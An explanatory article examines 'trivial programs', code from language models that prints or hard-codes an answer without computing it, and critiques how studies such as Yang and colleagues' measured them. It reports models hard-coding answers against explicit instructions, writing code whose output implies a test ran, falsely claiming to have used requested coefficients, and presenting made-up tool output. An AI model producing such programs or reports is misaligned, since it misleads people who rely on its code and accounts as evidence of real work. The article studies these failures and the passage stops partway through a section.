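# Trivial programs and invented solutions: what language models write when a reasoning problem is ambiguous or unfamiliar

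## What is a trivial program, and what makes a reasoning problem ambiguous?

A trivial program runs and returns an answer but does not compute that answer from the problem. The term comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often ask these models to solve a reasoning problem, such as a sum in words, a timetable or a logic puzzle, by writing a program. Usually the program computes the answer, but occasionally it does little more than print one. The most common form of trivial program contains a hard-coded answer, which is an answer written into the code as a fixed value. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Can LLMs Reason in the Wild with Programs?* after seeing the behaviour on exam questions that fit no obvious branch of mathematics or logic.

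### Why a model would write a program at all

Language models can explain a solution fluently and still get the arithmetic wrong. In program-aided reasoning, which several groups developed in 2022 and 2023, the model writes the problem as code and an interpreter runs the code to compute the answer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in ordinary sentences. The same model solved 72.0% of a standard set of school word problems with programs and 65.6% with sentences. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, the figures fell to 61.2% and 23.1%. They also compared 25 of the sentence-based solutions with and without the large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic. Program of Thoughts, from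 another group in the same year, works similarly. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), researchers working on word problems had already shown in 2017 how to break a problem into steps.

One of Gao and colleagues' own examples shows a kind of error that running code doesn't fix. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a shop. Reasoning in sentences, the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them and got 62, but the right answer is 74. Its arithmetic was correct, and the same mistake in Python would also have produced 62. An interpreter doesn't check whether a program represents the problem correctly, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this limit as the reason to add a separate check on how the model set the problem up.

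*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem-solving into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. In program-aided reasoning, the model does both the parsing and the planning. In SatLM, the model only parses the text into constraints, and a solver, software that searches for values satisfying them, finds the answer. This raised accuracy from 43.4% to 69.4% on word problems that require solving several equations together. The solver's guarantee covers only the constraints the model wrote, which may not match those of the problem.

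Researchers still ask for programs, partly so that an interpreter computes the answer and readers can inspect the calculation. For this reason, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, required models to answer 436 atmospheric-science problems with a function, then ran it in Python and graded the resulting number. Accuracy was only modestly higher than for answers in prose. The gain was clearer on problems that need repeated approximation, such as finding a particle's diameter from an equation in which the diameter also sets a correction term. In prose, models often stopped after one substitution or only noted that iteration was necessary, whereas their programs could repeat the calculation until it converged.

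### One puzzle, two programs

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, illustrate their definitions with a toy puzzle that is small enough to check by hand. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann is left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. Who sits where? Suppose for now that "left of" means immediately left. This program tries all six seatings and prints the ones that satisfy both clues:

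```python
from itertools import permutations

for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if bob == ann + 1 and cy != 1:
        print(f"Ann {ann}, Bob {bob}, Cy {cy}")
```

It prints one line: Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3. So does this one:

```python
print("Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3")
```

A check that compares the printed seating with an answer key passes both. Amonkar and colleagues found the same on harder scheduling, logic and planning problems. They had models write programs to solve them, and 26 of the hard-coded programs were written after the model had already reached a correct answer. All 26 passed the output check.

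A program can print a wrong answer, or it can print an answer it did not compute, and these two failures are easy to confuse. If the last condition in the long program were mistyped as `cy != 3`, the program would still compute its answer, but it would print Ann 2, Bob 3, Cy 1, which is wrong. The one-line program prints the right answer without computing anything, so an accuracy score would not detect its failure, though it would detect the mistyped condition.

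A program that only prints an answer is a problem when somebody relies on it as evidence, even if the puzzle, such as one with three chairs, is small enough to solve in one's head. People ask for a program because they want a search that does not depend on the model's reasoning in words, and a printed answer is exactly as reliable as that reasoning was. The program also cannot be reused for the next puzzle. If a clue changes, it has to be replaced, whereas a program that searches needs only one new condition.

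Many programs fall between these two. A program might set `cy = 3` because the model had already worked that out, and then search over Ann and Bob only. Amonkar and colleagues label such a program partly fixed. They label a program steered if it does search, but the model picked the search order or tie-break so that the program would return the model's own answer. Writing `cy != 1` makes a program neither partly fixed nor steered, because the puzzle states that restriction. The label therefore depends on where a value came from, which is not always clear from the code alone. A reader may have to check the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes while working on the problem and before writing its program.

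### When the problem is part of the trouble

"Left of" can also mean anywhere to the left. The condition then becomes `ann < bob`, and the searching program prints two lines: Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3; and Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2. The puzzle is underspecified, meaning that it allows several readings or lacks information needed for a single answer. A sensible reply gives both seatings or asks which reading the person meant.

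If we add the clue that Ann is not in chair 1, no seating works under either reading, because chair 1 would have to go to Bob, and Bob needs Ann on his left. The puzzle is now unanswerable, meaning that it has no correct answer. Here the cause is conflicting premises, but a missing fact can also make a question unanswerable, as when someone asks how old Cy is. The border with underspecified problems is not sharp. Roughly, a reader can list the candidate answers to an underspecified problem, whereas nothing in the puzzle narrows down Cy's age. Programming requests can be unanswerable too. One request in the test set from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) asks for code in which every thread acquires two locks, A and B, in the same order, but one thread starts with A and another with B. The correct reply is that this code can't be written.

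A solver can flag both conditions. In Ye and colleagues' system, it returns one signal when the constraints conflict and another when several solutions satisfy them, and the system can then decline to answer. An ordinary Python interpreter reports only that code failed to run. But the solver receives only the constraints, not the English. If the model has already resolved an ambiguity by writing `bob == ann + 1`, the solver finds a single seating and raises no flag. According to *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), models tend to resolve ambiguity by defaulting to the reading most common in their training data. Better translation would not always help, because a sentence does not always correspond to one formal statement, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out.

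Yang and colleagues used "ambiguous in scope" differently, for problems that fit no obvious formalism (a formal way to state a problem, such as arithmetic, predicate logic or a set of constraints), so that a program cannot fully solve them without further reasoning. One of their examples comes from a set of questions drawn from admission tests for law and business schools. Researchers give two dogs the same command and reward only one. Over time the unrewarded dogs stop obeying, and the passage concludes that dogs dislike unfair treatment. The task is to choose which of four further facts would be most useful in judging the argument, and the best choice is whether obedience also declines when neither dog gets a treat. The wording is clear and the answer is not in much doubt, but it is hard to say what a program for this question should compute. The seating puzzle, by contrast, has an obvious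 formalism but contains one ambiguous phrase. A good reply to the dog question would give an argument in words and acknowledge that code would add little. A model instructed to write code anyway can simply reason in words and write a program that prints the result.

A trivial program can also pass when the problem is clear but the verifier is weak. A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a model's output, such as a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker. The answer key for the seating puzzle is a weak verifier for testing whether a program searches. Multiple choice is weak in a similar way. On 670 atmospheric-science problems, Ran and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right option 94.5% of the time but computed the right value only 60.0% of the time when it could not see the options. In some responses, a model computed a value that was not among the options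 and then chose the nearest one. Part of the gap came from faulty answer keys, since 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems were defective. With those removed and lucky guesses corrected for, multiple choice still inflated scores by 12 to 27 points across the models tested. Test suites for code have had the same weakness. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) recount in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* that HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming tasks, came with so few tests per task that a later version raised the average to 764.

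### Which kind of hallucination?

Researchers call much of this "hallucination", but they use the word in incompatible ways. Lee and colleagues apply it to syntax errors, crashes, faulty logic and even code that is hard to maintain. Dasu and colleagues exclude ordinary bugs, which they define as those a perfect debugger could repair without changing what the code depends on. By this test, a sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an error, while code that imports a nonexistent library is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) classifies hallucinations by source, as output that is inconsistent with the input (intrinsic) or with the training data (extrinsic). *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) links the intrinsic kind to ambiguous or insufficient input, which would include an underspecified puzzle. Because the definitions vary so much, differences in scores across benchmarks partly reflect differences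 in what is counted, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns.

Three narrower senses are enough for trivial programs. A model can invent an answer, such as twelve for Cy's age. It can invent a premise, meaning a fact that isn't in the problem. Asked how to use a software package that does not exist, one model in Dasu and colleagues' study attributed the package to Microsoft, which removes the reader's reason to check. A model can also falsely claim that a computation took place. The one-line seating program does none of these as it stands, but a comment above the line reading "search all seatings" would falsely claim a computation.

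False claims of this sort can appear in working code. Of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected from 17 openly available models, 43% were code that could compile and run and was wrong only in its comments, names or explanation. Completely invented computations seem rarer. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten cases, all from smaller models, but they searched only the wording of responses and so probably missed some. Stronger models did something milder. For example, when a pollution problem specified which set of coefficients to use, GPT-5.5 used a different set and stated that it had used the one requested.

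Users cannot easily tell whether a program ran, and even a correct result doesn't show that one did. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents conversations in which the assistant presented made-up "output" as the result of running code, and some users didn't question it. The surrounding software can also contribute to false reports. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the share of wrong runs in which the model reported a result from a tool that had not run ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. But many models had written the tool request and the final answer together, and the test software read the final answer and stopped before the tool could start, so those rates describe the models in that particular set-up.

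### Problems unlike the training data

A problem is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the model's training data in content, form or difficulty. A problem can be unusual in only one of these ways. Seating puzzles are common on the internet, so a puzzle with thirty chairs is unusual only in difficulty, and a puzzle written in an invented notation is unusual only in form. The dog question comes from a dataset that has been public since 2020, so its text may well be in models' training data, but programs that solve such questions are presumably much scarcer.

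Researchers can usually only presume that a problem is unfamiliar to a model, because developers seldom publish what their models trained on. Yang and colleagues called their exam questions out-of-distribution, but they could only conjecture about the models' training data. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes the training data in broad categories, such as publicly available and proprietary data, so readers can't use it to check whether a particular puzzle was included. The same lack of disclosure makes it hard to identify extrinsic hallucinations as *HalluLens* defines them, because the definition depends on what the training data contained.

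Outsiders can build problems whose answers cannot have been in a model's training data. Dasu and colleagues did so by asking for fictional packages, for which no correct solution exists. Ran and colleagues drew new numbers for 346 of their problems, five times each, and recomputed the answers. Accuracy hardly changed, which counts against simple recall of textbook answers, but they were careful not to treat it as proof that familiarity gives no advantage. The model may still have seen the method for solving a problem many times, even when the numbers are new.

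## What did the study that named trivial programs find?

In a study posted in June 2024, Yang and colleagues objected that earlier program-writing systems always worked on problems whose type was known in advance. A system that sees only school arithmetic never has to decide whether arithmetic is the right tool. In the task they proposed, "reasoning in the wild", the model gets a problem of unknown type, which may combine several problems. It has to separate the parts, choose a formalism for each and write a program. The study first mentions trivial programs as a nuisance. Models kept producing them on one of the four datasets, and the researchers had to filter them out before using the data.

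The study tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the scores don't describe current models. The scoring method still matters because much of what the paper reports about trivial programs depends on how it counted them.

### Tactics and routing

The study guides each model with a "tactic", a written guideline for one way of attacking a problem. The term comes from interactive theorem provers, programs that help a person build a proof step by step. A tactic consists of a description, an action space and an observer. The description covers which problems the tactic suits and includes a code template. The action space lists the moves the model can make, with the input, function and output of each. The observer is ordinary software that parses each move, runs any code in it and returns the result.

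The paper prints one tactic in full, for predicate logic, the logic of "all", "some" and "if". Its template has a function that uses the solver Z3 to check whether the claim can hold together with the premises, and whether its negation can. The function returns "Agree" if only the claim can hold, "Contradict" if only the negation can, and "Uncertain" if both can. The language model may plan, build the logical model, revise the code or give an answer. It may also check the tactic and report "Tactic Bad" if the tactic cannot solve the problem.

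A model works through a tactic in steps. At each step it writes a thought and an action, and the observer returns an observation, usually the output of the code. The whole sequence, called a trajectory, ends when the model answers, or after seven steps or three errors in a row.

Routing is a tactic for choosing among the others. The model reads the whole problem, copies out one subproblem and names a tactic for it. A separate trajectory solves that subproblem and returns its answer to the routing trajectory as an observation. This repeats until the model has handled every part and can answer the original question. In some tests, Yang and colleagues left routing out and gave the model the right tactic.

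### Four datasets and their hybrids

Each of the four problem-solving tactics is paired with a public dataset. The math tactic is paired with GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the logic tactic with FOLIO, where the model judges whether a hypothesis agrees with some premises, contradicts them or is left open. The graph tactic is paired with proScript, which asks for a workable sequence of steps towards an everyday goal, such as opening a bank account. The fourth tactic, "general program", allows any of the same software libraries and is meant for problems that fit no formalism. It is paired with ReClor, the source of the question about the two dogs.

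For *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected 6,138 questions from open websites and books, 91% of them from real admission tests. They sorted the test portion into 17 types. Finding the flaw in an argument is the most common at 11.7%, and picking the conclusion that a passage supports most strongly makes up 5.6%. The dog question asks what would be useful to know to evaluate an argument, which is the rarest type at 1.3%.

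To make harder problems, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo blend two to four existing problems into one passage. Each answer option is a proposed solution to one of the original problems, and only one option is right. The easiest level combines two GSM8K problems. The hardest combines one problem each from GSM8K, FOLIO and ReClor with a fourth drawn from any of the three. Half of the passages keep the material from each problem together, and the other half interleave sentences from different problems.

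Blending introduced an error into one of the hybrid problems printed in the paper. In the original problem, a party has 15 males and 10 more girls than that, so there are 40 guests. Each gets two cans of soft drink, the cans come in boxes of eight at $5 a box, and the bill is $50. The blended passage adds that 25 people attended in total. With 25 guests the host needs seven boxes and pays $35, but the answer key still marks $50 as correct. The other option, which gives the size of a necklace collection as 35, is also wrong, so a model that read the passage carefully would find no correct option. The researchers had used language models to check that the blends preserved the original information, but this blend also added the incorrect total of 25.

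The finished dataset, ReWild, holds 6,700 trajectories, about 5,300 for training and 1,400 for testing. The test portion contains 235 ReClor questions and 500 hybrids. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus wrote the trajectories, working from examples the researchers prepared by hand. The researchers kept only trajectories that reached the right answer and included a program that ran. They used the training portion to fine-tune their own small model, TIGER-8B.

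### The dogs and the rhodopsin

After those steps, the ReClor trajectories still contained programs that ran but did nothing useful. Yang and colleagues describe two forms of these programs. In one, which they call a "fancy" chain of thought, the model reasons in the comments and the code just returns the conclusion. In the other, the model hard-codes the answer.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had already seen a model reason in comments when they gave it instructions but no worked examples. They made the model slightly less likely to produce the character `#`, which opens a comment in Python, and found that this improved results a great deal. This change would not prevent hard-coded constants, which need no comment. They also conjectured that programs were not the best option for commonsense questions.

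The 2024 paper prints two trivial programs, and the first is for the question about the dogs. The model wrote a class called `DogBehavior` that stores four values, one for each candidate fact, and a method that returns the value for a given number. The model chose the values itself: `True` for whether the dogs were used to rewards, 10 for the number of repetitions before they disobeyed, and `False` for the other two. The program then prints stored values. The passage gives no number of repetitions, so the 10 is an invented premise. The output also doesn't pick an answer, since the correct choice, the third fact, has the same value as the fourth, `False`. The model added a note below the code: "This code doesn't actually solve the problem and is intended for illustration only." The observer, which checked only that the code ran, returned "feedback ok".

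The other question concerns rhodopsin, a pigment in the retina. Its molecules change shape when light hits them, but they sometimes do so without light because of ordinary molecular motion, and this puts errors into the visual system. The motion is proportional to the temperature of the retina. Which conclusion does this best support? The answer is the second of four: animals whose bodies take on the temperature of their surroundings see less reliably in hot places than in cold ones. Shortened, the model's program amounts to this:

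```python
error_rates = [1 * t + 0 for t in range(100)]

consistent = {1: False, 2: True, 3: False, 4: False}
print("Statement 2 fits the passage:", consistent[2])
```

The first line computes an error rate for each of 100 temperatures, but the program never uses those rates. Its verdicts on the four statements are constants written into the code. This program has no disclaimer, and its output looks like the result of a test.

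### Measuring triviality with CodeBLEU

Yang and colleagues scored every model in three increasingly strict ways to count trivial programs. Accuracy is the share of problems with a right final answer. Accuracy with a program counts a right answer only if the model also wrote a program. The strictest score also requires the program's similarity to a reference program from ReWild to be at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat programs below 0.15 as trivial.

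The similarity measure is CodeBLEU. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted it from BLEU, a score for machine translation that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Their formula adds four parts, each with its own weight:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted BLEU + γ · syntax match + δ · data-flow match

The BLEU part compares the two programs as plain text. Weighted BLEU compares single words and symbols, and counts keywords of the programming language, such as `return`, five times as heavily as the rest. The syntax match is the share of subtrees in the reference program's syntax tree that also appear in the new program's tree, ignoring the names of variables and functions. The data-flow match is calculated the same way for links between variables, where a link means one variable gets its value from another.

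One example in the study compares a flawed copy of a short function with the original. The copy has the wrong return type, uses a variable before declaring it and lacks a closing bracket. It scores 75.43 on BLEU and 74.91 on weighted BLEU, and matches 13 of the original's 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of its three data-flow links (66.67). Weighting these four scores equally gives a total of 69.73 out of 100.

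Yang and colleagues set the weights to 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, to give more credit for similarity in how programs work than in how they look. Ren and colleagues had recommended similar weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. With Yang and colleagues' 2024 weights, the flawed copy would score 0.68, more than four times the pass mark, although it would not compile.

Ren and colleagues report correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings, but they calculated these from the average scores of three or four systems on each task. The correlations support using CodeBLEU to rank systems. They are little evidence that it can identify whether a single program is sound, which is what the 2024 study needed, let alone that 0.15 is the right cut-off. The 2024 researchers could have tested the cut-off on some good and bad programs they had labelled by hand, but they report no such test.

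### Where the points went

The paper's main evidence that trivial programs are widespread is the gap on ReClor between plain accuracy and the strictest score. The table gives results for models given the right tactic. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 235 (234 for Gemini 1.5 Pro), so the last two columns can show how many right answers each requirement removed.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and a program | Right answer and similarity of at least 0.15 | Removed: no program | Removed: low similarity |
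|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.81% | 84.68% | 71.06% | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 74.04% | 62.13% | 54.47% | 28 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.09% | 38.03% | 24.36% | 75 | 32 |
| Command R+ | 47.23% | 46.38% | 37.87% | 2 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.70% | 13.62% | 12.77% | 66 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 31.06% | 17.45% | 12.77% | 32 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.91% | 11.49% | 9.79% | 1 | 4 |

Under the heading of trivial programs and hallucination, Yang and colleagues report a general fall of 10 to 45 points and single out Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 45.7. But Gemini lost 32 of those points on questions it answered correctly without writing any program. It lost only 13.7 points to programs below the cut-off, almost exactly as many as GPT-4 Turbo, and each model had 32 such programs. Because Gemini wrote far fewer programs, these made up a larger share of its correct answers with a program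 (36%, compared with 16% for GPT-4 Turbo and 12% for GPT-4o).

Across all seven models, the two requirements removed 328 right answers, and in 209 of these cases the model had written no program at all. Skipping the program is a failure to follow instructions, which is how the paper treats it elsewhere. Claude 3 Sonnet skipped it on every dataset, and its overall accuracy fell from 40.83% to 12.09% once a program was required. The researchers attribute this to long prompts, since a typical trajectory is about 3,000 tokens (word fragments).

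That leaves 119 right answers with a dissimilar program, or 19% of the 643 right answers with any program. Some of these programs were probably sound, so the 19% can't be read as a rate of trivial programs. On GSM8K, where an ordinary arithmetic program can answer every question, the same cut-off removed 3.3 points from GPT-4o, 6.3 from GPT-4 Turbo and 8.8 from Command R+. A few of those programs may have been hard-coded too, but most were more likely short or unusually written. Command R+ lost slightly more on GSM8K than on ReClor. The GPT-4 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost at least twice as much on ReClor as on GSM8K, which suggests that short or unusual programs don't explain all of their loss on ReClor.

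Trivial programs did not make the models answer worse, although the paper states that they cause "a significant performance drop". In this set-up, the model gives its final answer in a separate action after the program has run, and it can take that answer from its reasoning in words. The drop appears because the stricter score doesn't count right answers that came with trivial programs. The score also misses any trivial program that came with a wrong answer.

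### What the reference programs were

A similarity score is less reliable when the reference program is bad. Language models wrote the reference programs in ReWild, and language models also decided which of them were trivial. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged every program, with hand-labelled examples in the prompt, and the majority vote set the label. The judges agreed fairly well (0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On programs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the majority vote was right 72% of the time, and 16% of these programs were bad ones that it labelled good.

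If that 16% is a share of all the labelled programs, as the wording suggests, then out of every 100 programs the vote accepted 16 trivial ones and at most 72 others. At least 18% of the accepted programs (16 of 88) were therefore trivial. The proportion in ReWild could be higher or lower, depending on how many trivial programs went into the filter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the ReClor trajectories probably still contain some. When the reference program is trivial, another trivial program passes because it resembles the reference, while a non-trivial program may fail.

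Two of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, also had an advantage because they wrote some of the references and were then scored on their resemblance to them. In addition, a ReClor question presumably entered the test set only if some model had answered it correctly with a program that the judges accepted. That would exclude many of the questions for which no sensible program exists, which are the ones most likely to produce trivial programs.

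A sound program can score low because it solves the problem in a different way. The seating puzzle with Ann, Bob and Cy can be solved by trying all six orders or by handing the clues to Z3, and the two programs would have little code in common. More open questions can be solved in more ways. GPT-4 Turbo's programs averaged 0.25 on ReClor and between 0.41 and 0.66 on the other datasets. Yang and colleagues took low scores like ReClor's as further evidence of trivial programs, but scores would also fall if models wrote nontrivial programs in different ways.

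Later researchers have found CodeBLEU unreliable on code that they could run and check. *CODE-DITING* (2025) criticises measures of this type for penalising correct programs that differ from the reference. In *EnvTrace* (2025), which tests code for controlling instruments at a particle accelerator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored over 80% on whether its code worked but only about 50% on CodeBLEU. Another model, Athene-v2, scored about 60% on CodeBLEU with code that contained critical errors. In *CONCUR* (2026), which covers programs that do several things at once, correct programs had a median CodeBLEU score of 0.536, and some incorrect ones scored higher. All these values are well above 0.15, so they don't show that the 2024 cut-off rejected good code. The GSM8K losses are better evidence of that. The later results do undermine the idea that a program scoring above the cut-off must actually work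 out the answer. The dog program has a class, two methods and a chain of conditions, which give CodeBLEU plenty of structure to match.

### Bare numbers and full sentences

GPT-4o scored 7.95% on GSM8K largely because it usually replied with a sentence when the instructions asked for a bare number, not because it got the arithmetic wrong. When Yang and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the right number, its score rose to 98.33%, and even the strictest score was 93.31%. The lenient rule would also accept a reply that mentions the right number for the wrong reason, but such errors could hardly account for a gap of 90 points.

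The abstract nevertheless states that accuracy on GSM8K "drops by at least 50%", and the version that Yang and colleagues published in November 2024 still includes this claim. That figure may refer partly to the hybrid problems. Nearly all of GPT-4o's drop on single problems was due to format.

The researchers called this overfitting. They conjectured that models had trained on GSM8K's worked answers, which are written in sentences, and kept imitating them. The premise has some support, since OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training questions, though not its test questions, in the original GPT-4's training data, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The researchers also point out that the format errors were exceptionally common only on GSM8K. But the other datasets ask for a label, an option number or a graph, which a chatbot is less likely to put in a sentence, so a habit of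 answering people politely would explain the result about as well.

### Was ReClor really unfamiliar?

Yang and colleagues attribute trivial programs to a lack of training. They argue that models generalise poorly to ReClor questions because the questions fit none of the formalisms that models are known to have been trained on. They inferred that the questions were unfamiliar partly from the nature of the questions and partly from the trivial programs themselves, which is circular if unfamiliarity is also meant to explain the programs.

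The text of the questions was probably not new to the models. When OpenAI compared its exam questions with GPT-4's training data, it found matches for 39% of those from the law school admission test, one of the two main sources of ReClor. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the method, which searches for three random 50-character strings from each question and can produce false matches. Models also answered more than 80% of ReClor questions correctly in ordinary prose. Programs that solve such questions may still have been rare in the training data, but perhaps only because they are of little use. Even a model trained on thousands of them would have little to compute when answering these questions.

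Models often wrote invalid Z3 code for FOLIO's logic problems and could not repair it after several attempts. The researchers again suspected a lack of training examples. Yet almost none of the right answers fell below the similarity cut-off, so if unfamiliar code was the difficulty, it led to crashes rather than trivial programs. FOLIO is only a loose comparison, though, because the template that came with the logic tactic would have raised similarity scores.

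### When the model had to choose the tactic

With routing, the ReClor scores fell much further, and the researchers concluded that models often failed to recognise which tactic the questions needed. The headings in the published table for these tests do not seem to match its contents. The column headed as the strictest accuracy lists 76.57% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, where its plain accuracy is 16.74%, but a stricter score cannot be higher than a looser one. The numbers make sense if that column shows how often the model recognised the right tactic, and the column before it shows the share of problems with the right answer, the right tactic and a sufficiently similar program.

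On that reading, GPT-4o chose the right tactic for 60% of the ReClor questions but answered only 5% correctly, down from 74% when it was given the tactic. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 54% of the time and answered 11% correctly. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right. Neither poor tactic recognition nor poor reasoning alone can produce scores this low, so something probably went wrong in passing answers between the two levels, or in their format.

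On the hybrid problems, GPT-4o picked the right option 66.4% of the time, but it met the full standard, which requires the right tactic and a sufficiently similar program for every option, only 15.8% of the time. On pairs of arithmetic problems, both GPT-4 models met the full standard 46% of the time. When the blend was certain to include a ReClor question, GPT-4o met it 1% of the time at one level, and every other commercial model scored zero. Interleaving the sentences made little difference. The full standard combines all the weaknesses described above, including blends that may have no right answer, so a score near zero does not show which weakness was responsible.

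### Is a trivial program a fair reply?

The researchers call trivial programs a shortcut, but also say that models produce them when "forced" to write code for such questions. If no program can settle a question but the instructions require one, a model has few good options: it can refuse, answer in words, or write something that satisfies the instruction in form only.

Even a better program would add little to the answer to the dog question. It could list two explanations of the dogs' behaviour, that they dislike unfairness or that they simply lose interest once the treats stop. It could then record what each explanation predicts about each of the four candidate facts and search for the fact on which the predictions differ, which is the third. The program would actually perform that search, but the whole argument is in the predictions, and the model would have worked those out in words,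 so the code would give almost no reassurance to someone who distrusts that reasoning.

The model had less reason to write a trivial program for the rhodopsin question. Its premises, that more heat means more motion and more motion means more error, translate into constraints. With the added premise that an animal's retina warms with its body, the solver check from the logic tactic should return "Agree" for the second statement and "Uncertain" for the other three. Yu and colleagues explain two of their sample questions with if-then formulas, so at least some ReClor questions can be formalized. The model's program began in the right direction, but then dropped its calculation and printed a constant.

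The two programs also differ in honesty. Anyone who read the dog program with its note would know that the code had not settled the question, whereas the rhodopsin program implies that a test took place. Yang and colleagues' study labels both as bad programs. That is reasonable for choosing training data, since neither is worth imitating, but the label is too coarse for judging the model's conduct.

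The scoring also penalized the most sensible reply to a problem that does not suit the logic tactic. The tactic lets a model report the mismatch, but a model that did so and then answered correctly in words would fail both of the stricter scores. Some of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 75 correct answers without a program may have been such replies. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, later argued that for problems no algorithm solves, such as judging emotions, one could skip the program without harming accuracy or interpretability. In their tests, asking for code on such tasks slightly lowered accuracy. But they also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash hard-coded its answer in more than half of its programs for tasks that an algorithm can solve, so unsuitable questions cannot be the only cause of hard-coding.

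## How often do recent models write programs that do not compute their answers?

Yang and colleagues could learn little from similarity scores about what a program did. Two studies from late 2026 classify the programs themselves, with very different results. In September, Adikari and Herath (2026) reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* that 38.4% of 7,593 programs did not compute the answer they were meant to return. In November, Amonkar and colleagues found that only 47 of 1,791 programs (2.6%) were hard-coded. The two groups used different models, problems and instructions, and counted slightly different things.

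### A thousand problems in bulk

Adikari and Herath wanted to know whether a company can trust inexpensive models to write business software in bulk to a written specification. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with a mix of insight and programming. Each puzzle has a single numerical answer, and the difficulty runs from trivial to nearly intractable. The researchers gave the models 992 of the first 1,000 puzzles and withheld the other eight for a separate test.

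Each model worked through a coding tool, which let it read the problem files and write code files by itself. Gemini and GPT ran in Cursor, and Haiku ran in both Cursor and Claude Code. One prompt asked for a shared Java class with the solutions to a hundred problems, and another asked for a separate class for each problem. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations of model, tool and prompt once.

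For every problem, the model had to write a method (a function that belongs to a class) that computes the answer and passes it to a function called `setAnswer`. The prompt required the model to keep the first code it generated, without validating it, and prohibited inserting known answers directly. The prompt included no instructions for problems the model could not solve.

A Python script then sorted the methods into six classes.

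| Class | What the method does | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine computation | Contains code that attempts the problem, and returns its result | 4,434 |
| Literal despite real code | Computes something, but returns a fixed value instead | 246 |
| Hard-coded constant | Returns a fixed value and computes nothing | 1,280 |
| Acknowledged placeholder | Returns a made-up value, with a comment admitting it | 317 |
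| Prose in place of a value | Returns a sentence where a number belongs | 100 |
| Answer never set | Returns without calling `setAnswer` | 1,216 |

Adikari and Herath treat the top two classes as attempts at the problem. The other four classes contain 2,913 methods, or 38.4%. This rate ranged from 4.7% to 87.0% across configurations. The table counts only methods in the "genuine computation" class as attempts, and its last column covers only attempts that returned an answer.

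| Model and tool | Classes | Methods written | Did not compute the answer | Attempts that returned an answer | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Cursor | Separate | 892 | 4.7% | 575 | 12.9% |
| Haiku, Claude Code | Separate | 969 | 16.4% | 768 | 7.2% |
| Haiku, Claude Code | Shared | 992 | 18.9% | 721 | 9.0% |
| Haiku, Cursor | Shared | 795 | 28.6% | 440 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Cursor | Separate | 992 | 41.8% | 577 | 14.0% |
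| Gemini, Cursor | Separate | 972 | 44.0% | 455 | 46.4% |
| Gemini, Cursor | Shared | 989 | 59.9% | 327 | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Cursor | Shared | 992 | 87.0% | 128 | 90.6% |

Across all runs, the share of programs that did not compute their answers was 17% for Haiku, 52% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.4 mini. The rate was lower for separate classes than for shared ones in all four pairings of model and tool, so writing many solutions into one file may encourage shortcuts. Checking only the form of the code would not have revealed the problem, because all 7,593 methods had the required name and return type. When the researchers ran the code, 88.0% of requests got an answer, and 12.9% of those answers were correct.

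### How firm is the 38.4%?

The script's label "answer never set" is wrong for most of the 1,216 methods that have it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 1,191 of them, yet both of its configurations returned an answer to every request. The script evidently failed to follow answers that a method fetched from somewhere else. In the shared-class configuration, 792 of these methods called a function that makes up a number, so they do count as trivial programs.

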